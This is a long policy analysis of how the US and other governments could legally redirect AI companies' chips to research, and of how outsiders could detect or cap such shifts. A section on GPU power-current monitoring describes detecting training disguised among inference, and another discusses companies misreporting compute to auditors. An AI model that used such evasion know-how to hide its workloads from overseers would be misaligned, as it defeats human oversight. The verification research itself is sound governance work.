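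According to the Code of Federal Regulations, Commerce cannot use its priority rules on communications services, which a separate executive order covers. That exclusion probably applies to the networks that carry requests to a data centre, but not to the computing inside it. Under the Code's *Limitations on placing rated orders*, Commerce has authority over any service the president has not assigned to another department, so its rules would most likely cover orders for computing.

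The requirement that an order serve national defence is a tighter limit. National defence here means military and energy production, space, homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure and directly related activities. Research on defending power grids against AI cyberattacks would easily qualify. A general effort to build a better model than China's would need a link to one of these programmes, though a determined administration could probably find one.

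A supplier can also refuse certain rated orders unless Commerce directs otherwise. It can refuse to provide a service it doesn't perform, or an item it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. If it has sold some of the item in that time, it must accept orders up to the amount or share of production it sold. Nobody has tested how this applies to AI, but on a natural reading, a company would have to accept orders for capacity in its serving fleet and could refuse them for much of the rest. Anthropic, for example, would have to accept orders for Claude because it sells access to it, but could refuse an ordinary rated order for a model it had never released.

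### Orders that divert a fleet

The allocation power comes closest to redirection as people usually imagine it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Types of allocations orders* describes three orders that Commerce can issue. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have yet to arrive. An allotment caps how much of a resource may go to a particular use. A directive can make a company divert services or facilities "from one purpose to another".

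A directive could therefore require OpenAI to move half of its serving chips to defence research. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*, Commerce can use allocation only when rated orders cannot meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. The Transportation Department's parallel rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), prohibit retail rationing and require the government to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. An order that took all of one company's chips and none of its rivals' would be hard to justify under a rule like that.

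The Act also bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that it is scarce, critical and otherwise unobtainable without appreciable hardship. President Trump made such a finding for medical supplies in March 2020. This limit is worded only in terms of materials, so it would apply more clearly to chips than to computing sold as a service.

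The government has barely used the allocation power except to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). He adds that courts have become sceptical when the government claims vast powers from vague wording.

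### Payment and protection from claims

A company that fills a rated order gets paid, but it can't charge more than it does for comparable orders. At customers' prices, model access is an expensive way for the government to get chips. Customers pay Anthropic about six times what the serving chips cost, so a third of its serving fleet would cost the government about $5.7 billion a quarter, while the same chips cost Anthropic about $0.9 billion.

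The government could save money by sending the rated order to a cloud company instead. Amazon already rents out bare chips, so it couldn't claim not to offer that service. To fill the order, Amazon might have to take chips from customers with unrated contracts, and Anthropic is one of the largest of those customers. Anthropic could then lose both research and serving chips without receiving an order itself.

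It would also have trouble suing Amazon. Under the U.S. Code, nobody is liable for damages that result directly or indirectly from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In the 1970s, Eastern Air Lines sued the planemaker McDonnell Douglas for delivering its jets late, and a jury awarded it about $24.5 million. An appeals court threw out the award in 1976, partly because military orders for the Vietnam War had taken priority. Many of the government's requests in that case had been informal.

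The liability shield that comes with a government order could be worth a lot to a company that already wanted to redirect its fleet. Without it, Anthropic's enterprise customers might be able to claim more than $26 billion under the caps in their contracts, as estimated earlier. An order would remove most of that risk, so a company might privately welcome one or even ask for it. It is unsettled whether the shield also covers injuries, such as harm to a hospital patient.

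### The Act's expiry date

The Defense Production Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. It was due to expire on 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the date to December. The American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the bill covered the Act, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September.

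Another extension is likely. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A separate bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would renew it for five years and change some of its terms. But the Act lapsed for most of a year starting in October 1990, and for about two months in late 2025.

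During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, though they can arguably keep ordering under contracts already rated. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, the protection from damages survives. The Gulf War fell within the 1990–91 lapse, so President George H. W. Bush relied on older military procurement laws to give defence orders priority. Those laws mostly concern goods for the armed forces, so they would be a weaker basis for ordering AI research.

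### Could the president seize a data centre?

The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. The president therefore has only a weak legal basis for taking over a data centre by decree.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president had no such power without authority from Congress. Courts now usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which the president's power is greatest with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has refused. Congress had considered a similar seizure power in 1947 and rejected it.

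A seizure of data centres today would probably fall near the weak end of Jackson's scale, since Congress dropped the requisition power and never restored it. The government could argue that "allocate facilities" gives it the same power. That argument isn't hopeless, but a seizure, unlike a directive, takes control of the building away from its owner.

The one remaining route to a takeover is the Military Selective Service Act, which lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses an order for the armed forces. The Act covers "articles or materials", and a court may well find that the output of an AI model is neither. It also requires a refusal, so a company could avoid seizure by accepting the order under protest and suing.

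Any seizure would be expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for private property, and that can include more than rent. During World War II, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the owner had no other way to serve its customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the lost customer base in addition to rent. An AI company in the same position would have a far larger claim, because its customers are worth much more than its chips.

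### What each kind of takeover needs

A government could buy capacity, get access to it ahead of other customers, direct what research runs on it, or take physical control of it. These options require quite different powers, people and model weights.

| Step | Law | Staff | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy capacity | An ordinary contract and money from Congress | Government or contractor researchers | Stay with the company if the government buys model access |
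| Jump the queue | A rated order | Government or contractor researchers | Stay with the company if the government orders model access |
| Direct the research | The company's consent, or an order that a court might block | The company's own researchers | The company uses its own |
| Take physical control | New authority from Congress in most cases | Site operators and AI engineers | The government needs them, along with the keys that unlock them |

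Buying capacity is the simplest option, and the government could do it on a large scale. Under Title III of the Act, it can also make loans, commit to purchases and install equipment in private facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. These measures would add capacity without taking any from customers, but only as fast as suppliers could build it.

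If a government bought access to a company's released model, or ordered the company to provide it, government researchers could run a great many agents, much as any large customer does. But the agents would need other chips to test their ideas, and the government would have to get those from a cloud company or its own laboratories. If the government had chips but no access to a leading company's weights, it could run only open models, which are some months behind the best.

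Directing a company's research is much harder. The priority power excludes contracts of employment, so the government can't use it to make researchers work on a project or stay in their jobs. Ordering a company to develop a new model also looks like ordering a product it doesn't make. Rozenshtein considers a similar demand, that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. He thinks the government would have some support in the law's text but would face serious objections. He compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a judge refused one of those. The FBI was relying on a weaker law, so the government would start from a better position against an AI company.

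Physically seizing the data centres would be the most difficult option and would yield the least research. When Truman seized the steel mills, he left the companies' own presidents in charge. A government that seized data centres would need to do the same, at least at first, because most of the people who know how to run a large AI model on thousands of chips work for the AI companies. Some sites also hide the model weights from whoever operates the hardware, so physical control of those sites would not be enough to run Claude.

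A government willing to allocate chips across the whole industry could still increase capacity more than any single company could. The five American developers' fleets totaled about 6.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Giving all of it to OpenAI's research would have multiplied OpenAI's R&D compute by about seven, compared with two from redirecting its own serving fleet. But OpenAI couldn't have used much of the added compute, because its software isn't written for most of Google's and Amazon's chips. The other companies would also have had to stop their own research, which a court would find much harder to accept than a demand for priority access.

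### Powers over communications and foreign dealings

The Communications Act of 1934 gives the president more direct control, but mainly over networks. In a proclaimed war or threat of war, the president can close wire communication facilities or let a government department use them, with compensation for the owners. The Act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services "incidental" to sending messages. A lawyer could argue that this covers a data centre that runs AI models for customers over the internet, but most of the work done there is computing rather than sending messages. The power is also better suited to cutting off customers than to starting research.

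The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 also affects demand. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. An order could stop American companies from serving customers in particular countries, which would free the chips those customers used, but it could not dictate how the companies used them. The president can confiscate foreign property under this law only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and an American company's own chips would normally be out of reach. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the law, which suggests that a court would not interpret it as granting a power to run data centres.

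### Pressure on AI companies in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the closest the government has come to using the Defense Production Act on an AI model. Anthropic's contract banned the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Officials said the consequences of refusing included using the Act to get the software anyway, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

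The Pentagon wanted to use the model without those restrictions, and Rozenshtein thinks neither side had a clearly winning argument. Anthropic could argue that it doesn't sell a Claude without usage rules to anyone. The government could reply that only the terms differ, not the model, and that the Act lets it allocate services on whatever conditions it considers necessary. That broad wording arguably favours the government.

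By that Friday, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, Lawfare reported. A federal appeals court upheld a designation in September, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, call the threat to use the Act probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, which seems too strong for an order nobody issued. The threat did cause political damage, though. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warn that using the Act this way would destroy bipartisan support for the law, which needs regular renewal.

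On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to a Lawfare analysis published that October. The models came back on 1 July. For those 19 days the government decided what Anthropic could sell, but Anthropic kept its chips and could presumably use them for research or to serve customers of its other models.

The third case concerns research itself. According to a summary on Digg, the New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to their findings, but they did not announce a pause.

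All three cases show that officials can influence an AI company without owning its chips. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, observes that the possibility of using a power sometimes gives the government enough leverage. But starting a research programme takes more than the obedience needed to stop a sale or a line of research, because it requires people who want the programme to work. Nothing in 2026 tested whether the government could get that commitment from an unwilling company.

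### A reserve fleet agreed in advance

A government that expects to need computing capacity in a crisis could arrange it beforehand, as the US military does with aircraft. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, airlines promise to make planes available to the military in an emergency in return for access to its peacetime passenger and cargo business. The military can call up the planes in three stages, from a regional crisis to national mobilisation. The airlines keep operating them with their own crews, and the military pays for the flights.

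By 2021, the US military had activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet three times, for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the evacuation from Afghanistan. The last activation used only 18 aircraft from six airlines, so most passengers noticed nothing.

A computing version could also work in stages. Suppose a company with OpenAI's 2025 split promised 10% of its serving chips in the first stage, 30% in the second and 80% in the third. Moving those chips to research would multiply its total research capacity by 1.1, 1.3 or 1.8. The first stage could draw almost entirely on unused capacity and chips serving free users. The 20% left after the third stage would keep serving hospitals, utilities and other customers who cannot safely lose the service.

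The Defense Production Act already provides a way to arrange government use of the capacity. The president can approve voluntary agreements between companies to prepare for a threat to national defence, and the companies get some protection from antitrust law. The military uses such an agreement to reserve space on commercial ships.

But research is harder to reserve than transport. The military can tell an airline to fly 200 soldiers to Kuwait and check whether they arrive. A research agreement would have to settle in advance which models the company provides, who chooses the problems, who sees the results and who decides when the emergency is over. The company would also want the right to exclude its unreleased models. Still, negotiating these terms before an emergency should produce better answers than negotiating them under a deadline.

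### China, Britain and sites abroad

China's government has broader formal powers. Under its National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since July 2010, the state can requisition civilian equipment, facilities and sites once it has ordered a mobilisation and its own reserves fall short. Organisations and individuals must comply, and the state owes them compensation. The law exempts homes, household necessities and what welfare institutions need for the people in their care, but it has no exemption for businesses that depend on a cloud service.

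The Chinese government may not need legal powers to take over capacity. Companies such as Alibaba depend on it for licences and contracts, so officials could ask for capacity long before declaring a mobilisation. Alibaba also develops models and runs its own cloud, so the government could deal with one company, whereas the US government would have to deal with both an AI developer and the cloud companies it rents from. This makes *AI 2027*'s merger of Chinese AI research more plausible legally than its American equivalent, although getting rival teams to share software and ideas would be no easier in China.

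In the United Kingdom, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations to requisition property, with or without compensation, in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations must be necessary and proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No British government has used this part of the Act, even in the coronavirus pandemic, and the threat of falling behind in AI research would be an unusual reason to use it for the first time.

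British powers would also be limited to what is in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of Alphabet's chips are elsewhere. A British minister could take over a local data centre and still have no right to Gemini's weights.

The same problem arises for American companies' sites abroad. The US government can order an American company to use its overseas chips for defence work, but the host government controls the building, the power supply and the border, and could forbid the change or requisition the chips. Foreign owners of data centres in the United States are not exempt from such orders. Since 2023, the US government has been able to spend Title III money on some projects in Britain and Australia as well as Canada, so it can help build capacity in allied countries that it could not commandeer.

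### Customers who depend on the service

When Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, he had it keep serving the military for up to six months, which suggests how hard these services are to replace. The Pentagon had chosen the timing, and it has more money and more alternative suppliers than almost any other customer. A sudden allocation order could leave a hospital only a few hours to find a replacement.

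Most firms would lose time and money, and the loss would presumably be at least as large as what they pay for the service. If the government took one company's capacity, many of its customers could move to a rival. If it took capacity from all the leading companies at once, the remaining suppliers would have far too few chips, and prices would rise for everyone who still had access. Small firms would suffer most, since they rarely have reserved capacity or a second supplier.

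The danger to hospitals, power companies and emergency services depends on what they use AI for. If a hospital uses it to draft letters, staff can write them themselves, but a hospital that has rebuilt its triage or staffing around an AI system may no longer have enough people to work without it, and patients could die before it had time to hire more. Government agencies have the same weakness, including some that would be managing the emergency response.

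The Defense Production Act can protect these users as well as displace them. Emergency preparedness also counts as national defence, so an agency could place a rated order to keep a hospital network's AI service running. If the research orders carried the same rating, the company would have to prioritise the order with the earlier delivery date. A DX rating on the research would put it ahead of the hospitals unless Commerce intervened. Officials would therefore need to decide which services to protect before they took the chips.

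## Could outsiders detect or limit a shift?

Customers would notice a sudden redirection within hours, but they could not tell what the company was doing with the chips. A gradual shift could go on for months before anyone outside had good evidence. Several groups have therefore proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, or that governments require them to reserve a minimum share for customers. The main state laws on frontier AI, in California and New York, require neither.

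### Signs from outside

Tighter usage limits would probably be the first sign. Answers might also come more slowly if the company used bigger batches. It might withdraw its largest models or stop releasing new ones. Over the following weeks its sales would fall, and its rivals' sales would probably rise.

All of these signs have other explanations. A May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, and a company short of chips would tighten its usage limits even if it weren't moving any chips to research. It would be more suspicious if a company whose fleet was known to be growing tightened limits even during hours of low demand.

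A gradual shift is harder to see because existing customers keep their service. If a company gives all its new chips to research, outsiders notice only that it turns away new business or raises prices. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where customers' share of compute spending had fallen to about 27% by the first half of 2026. Outsiders could not work this out until the company's share-sale filing appeared in late October, and even then Downing and others had to estimate the split.

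Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it will have to publish accounts every quarter, usually within about six weeks of the quarter's end. Even then, a redirection that began on 1 January and lasted three months would be over before the accounts for those months came out in May.

### Electricity and cryptographic proofs

A chip uses about as much power answering a research agent as answering a customer, so a shift might barely change a site's electricity use. Agents could run when customer demand is low and flatten the daily cycle in power use, but discounted customer work does that too. The cloud company that runs the site might see more, because answers to customers are sent out of the site, while much of an agent's work stays inside.

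Power measurements are more useful if the chips move to training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing to a chip for 23.4 hours while it idled, trained models or ran inference. A detector built only from recordings of idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals containing training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, after a median of three seconds.

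The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a million monitored chips would produce about 114,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. The bigger limitation is that the method would miss a switch from serving customers to running AI agents, since both are inference, though it could catch a switch to training.

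Cryptographic proofs have a similar gap, because proving which model produced a response does not prove who requested it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes proofs of this kind. Anthropic suggests that they could help check compliance with pacing rules, which slow the development of frontier AI. For example, a company could use them to show that its research agents ran on an older, permitted model. The best evidence of who made the requests, however, is in the company's own records.

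### Dean and Larsen's disclosures

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that companies publish a summary of those records and let an outsider check it. A company would first log every workload on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used and the person or account responsible. Entries for inference would also name the model. If an internal agent launched experiments, its entry would link to them so that an auditor could follow the work from one job to the next.

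The company would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100e, and AI and human reviewers would classify each workload as capabilities work or not. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This includes algorithm experiments, data generation, training, and the internal inference that supports them. The company would also estimate how much compute sat idle, for example as spares or in new racks.

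Next, it would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method and likely errors. Each report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, with the odds of choosing a project proportional to its compute. A project that used a tenth of the compute in this category would have about a 96% chance of appearing in the sample. Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report.

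Dean and Larsen illustrate the reports with invented shares for a company before and after it slows its capabilities work.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
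| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Pacing would cut capabilities compute by 70%, from a 66% share to 20%. These headline figures apparently combine the first two rows, and the 1% comes from subtracting the other published shares. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

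They also examine how companies might misreport their compute and conclude that the basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown. They think the error could stay at about 6% with stronger auditing, even if a company had good reason to cheat. If this means 6 percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 20% for capabilities might be using 26%.

With an error of that size, an auditor could still catch a full redirection in the first report. A gradual one would take longer to detect. If Anthropic's fleet grew fourfold in a year and all the new chips went to research, customers' share would fall from 27% to 21% in a little over two months.

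### A minimum share for customers

Disclosure alone would not limit a shift. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes that the government require companies to use a minimum share of their compute, such as 70%, to serve outside customers. Another 25% would go to safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. A 100% minimum would amount to a pause, because companies would have no compute left for training.

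Auditors with extensive access to the company would check that the customers were real. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because serving customers could otherwise become a way of doing research. For the safety share, auditors would mainly check that the company published its code and results. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and give the benefits to its competitors.

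To reach 70%, Anthropic would have to sell about 2.6 times as much of its compute as it did in early 2026. Its customers pay several times what the chips cost and demand exceeds supply, so a minimum might well raise its revenue at first, even if prices fell. The main drawback for Anthropic would be slower research.

A minimum share would also enlarge the fleet that a later redirection could use. In Dean and Larsen's unpaced example, moving the 19% of compute that serves customers to capabilities work would multiply capabilities compute by 1.3. In their paced example, customers get 51%, and moving it would multiply capabilities compute by 3.6. Under the 70% minimum, the same move would multiply it by 15. The AI Futures Project recognises this danger in international agreements, because compute held back from research could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

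The AI Futures Project regards fixed shares as second best because they gain most of their extra time early, when models are weaker. It would rather slow down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety. The economist Li Gan gives a reason to prefer the early delay when a foreign rival keeps racing. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), some rules that slow the leader late let the rival catch up when both have highly capable systems. Those rules raise the world's risk even though they lower the leader's own.

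The think tank IFP proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Only companies that passed a threshold would face incentives to move compute and staff elsewhere, for example to inference and new applications.

### Gan's model of who gives up compute

If a company has to do more safety research, it can take the chips from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for one company over 18 months, from when AI automates coding to when it surpasses top experts in every field. The company's compute doubles every six months. At the start, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

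The danger of catastrophe in any month is

λ = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of using models of the current capability, *k* is the danger added by each unit of capability gained, and *v* is how fast capability is rising. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. At the starting share, safety research adds 0.086 to *S* each month, which halves the danger at any given capability level about every eight months.

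A regulator tries to minimize the total danger. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value they would otherwise have received from the service over the 18 months, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also delays the end of the period, when the research chips become free to serve customers. Customers lose more from the delay if they could use a lot of those chips. Gan finds that if customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute once the period ended, taking the safety chips from them does less harm than slowing capability research. If they could use less, capability research should give up chips too.

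A strict minimum on compute for customers could prevent a company from moving chips to safety research, even when doing so would lower the modelled probability of catastrophe. Without extra safety research, that probability is 75%. It falls to 58% if the company takes enough chips from customers to keep safety research at 14.8% of its compute throughout, and to 51% if safety research starts with more than a third of compute and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Capability research keeps 50% of compute throughout, so the whole reduction comes from moving chips from customers to safety research.

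The fall from 75% to 51% is the result of a calibration, and nobody has measured either probability. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose judgement Gan also used to set how productive safety research is. If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. If the danger continues after the 18 months, the plan with a constant 14.8% safety share leaves the probability above 99%.

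The threshold also depends heavily on the inputs, rising to 97% if capability research starts with 65% of compute instead of 50%. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should take any extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and other internal work, so the true research share could be low enough to reverse that advice.

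### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act will require safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires a company to disclose how much of its compute serves customers, and moving chips to research is not in itself a safety incident.

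Dean and Larsen would have companies disclose the compute shares in the SB 53 framework at first, and later in financial accounts or under a regulation with penalties strong enough to deter false reports. The whistleblower protection could also help, since a company could hardly move most of its fleet without many of its engineers knowing.

The White House reached a voluntary accord with six AI and chip companies in September 2026. The accord provides for independent auditors but, as Gan points out, sets no amount of compute for safety research. Companies may also lack the records auditors would need. Anthropic based its estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute on best-effort labels from a single week. It also says in its share-sale filing that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

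Auditors need money and independence. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) reports that the state's legislature passed SB 813, a bill that would certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Stan also reports that the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI paid for the credits.

Two proposals would limit which models can do AI research but not how many chips they use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The AI Futures Project's version would let companies use only models that finished training about nine months earlier. Under either rule, a company could still redirect its whole fleet to internal research, as long as the agents ran on an old enough model.

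Checking such a wait would require much the same records as checking compute shares. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors would have to account for all the company's chips and confirm that none of its internal work used the restricted model. Lifland also warns against delaying only training runs, because researchers would keep finding better methods and the company could apply them all at once when the delay ended.

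### The case against

Companies would object that the reports reveal trade secrets. A report every two weeks could show rivals when a company had started a big training run or was running short of chips for customers. Anthropic has already published enough for rivals to estimate its split over half a year, so the added harm would come mostly from the frequency and detail. Publishing later would reduce that harm but also give outsiders less warning.

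The categories are also open to dispute. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and says a regulator would find them very hard to separate. It proposes publishing the safety work, but that might lead companies to keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. In Gan's model, the overlap matters when the regulator has to set fixed shares before knowing how safety research works. The plan is then at most 0.15 percentage points worse than an informed one if safety work doesn't improve capabilities, but up to 5.9 points worse if it does.

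Research could also move to models or companies the rule doesn't cover. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, other models soon took up most of the freed chips. Similarly, a limit on one company could push research to a partner, which would buy access as an ordinary customer and send back the results. Lifland therefore wants auditors to check for research that a company does through models it or its rivals have released. Such checks are much harder than reading one company's logs, especially if the partner is abroad.

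A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Dean and Larsen hope that verified reports would let rivals trust one another enough to slow down together, but trust doesn't remove the advantage of going faster. Countries face the same problem. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival six months behind catches up with a halted leader in 12 months, because 81% of its progress at first comes from the leader's ideas. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up, so the two figures are not independent. A government that feared losing the race could also suspend a customer minimum or override it with emergency powers.

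Even if both countries pause research, monitoring gets harder with time because their stocks of chips keep growing. A country that secretly resumed research could then advance faster than before. In Gan's example, the time the rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to less than six after two years. Monitoring can sustain the agreement for about 19 months at the assumed cost, or nearly 32 months at half that cost.
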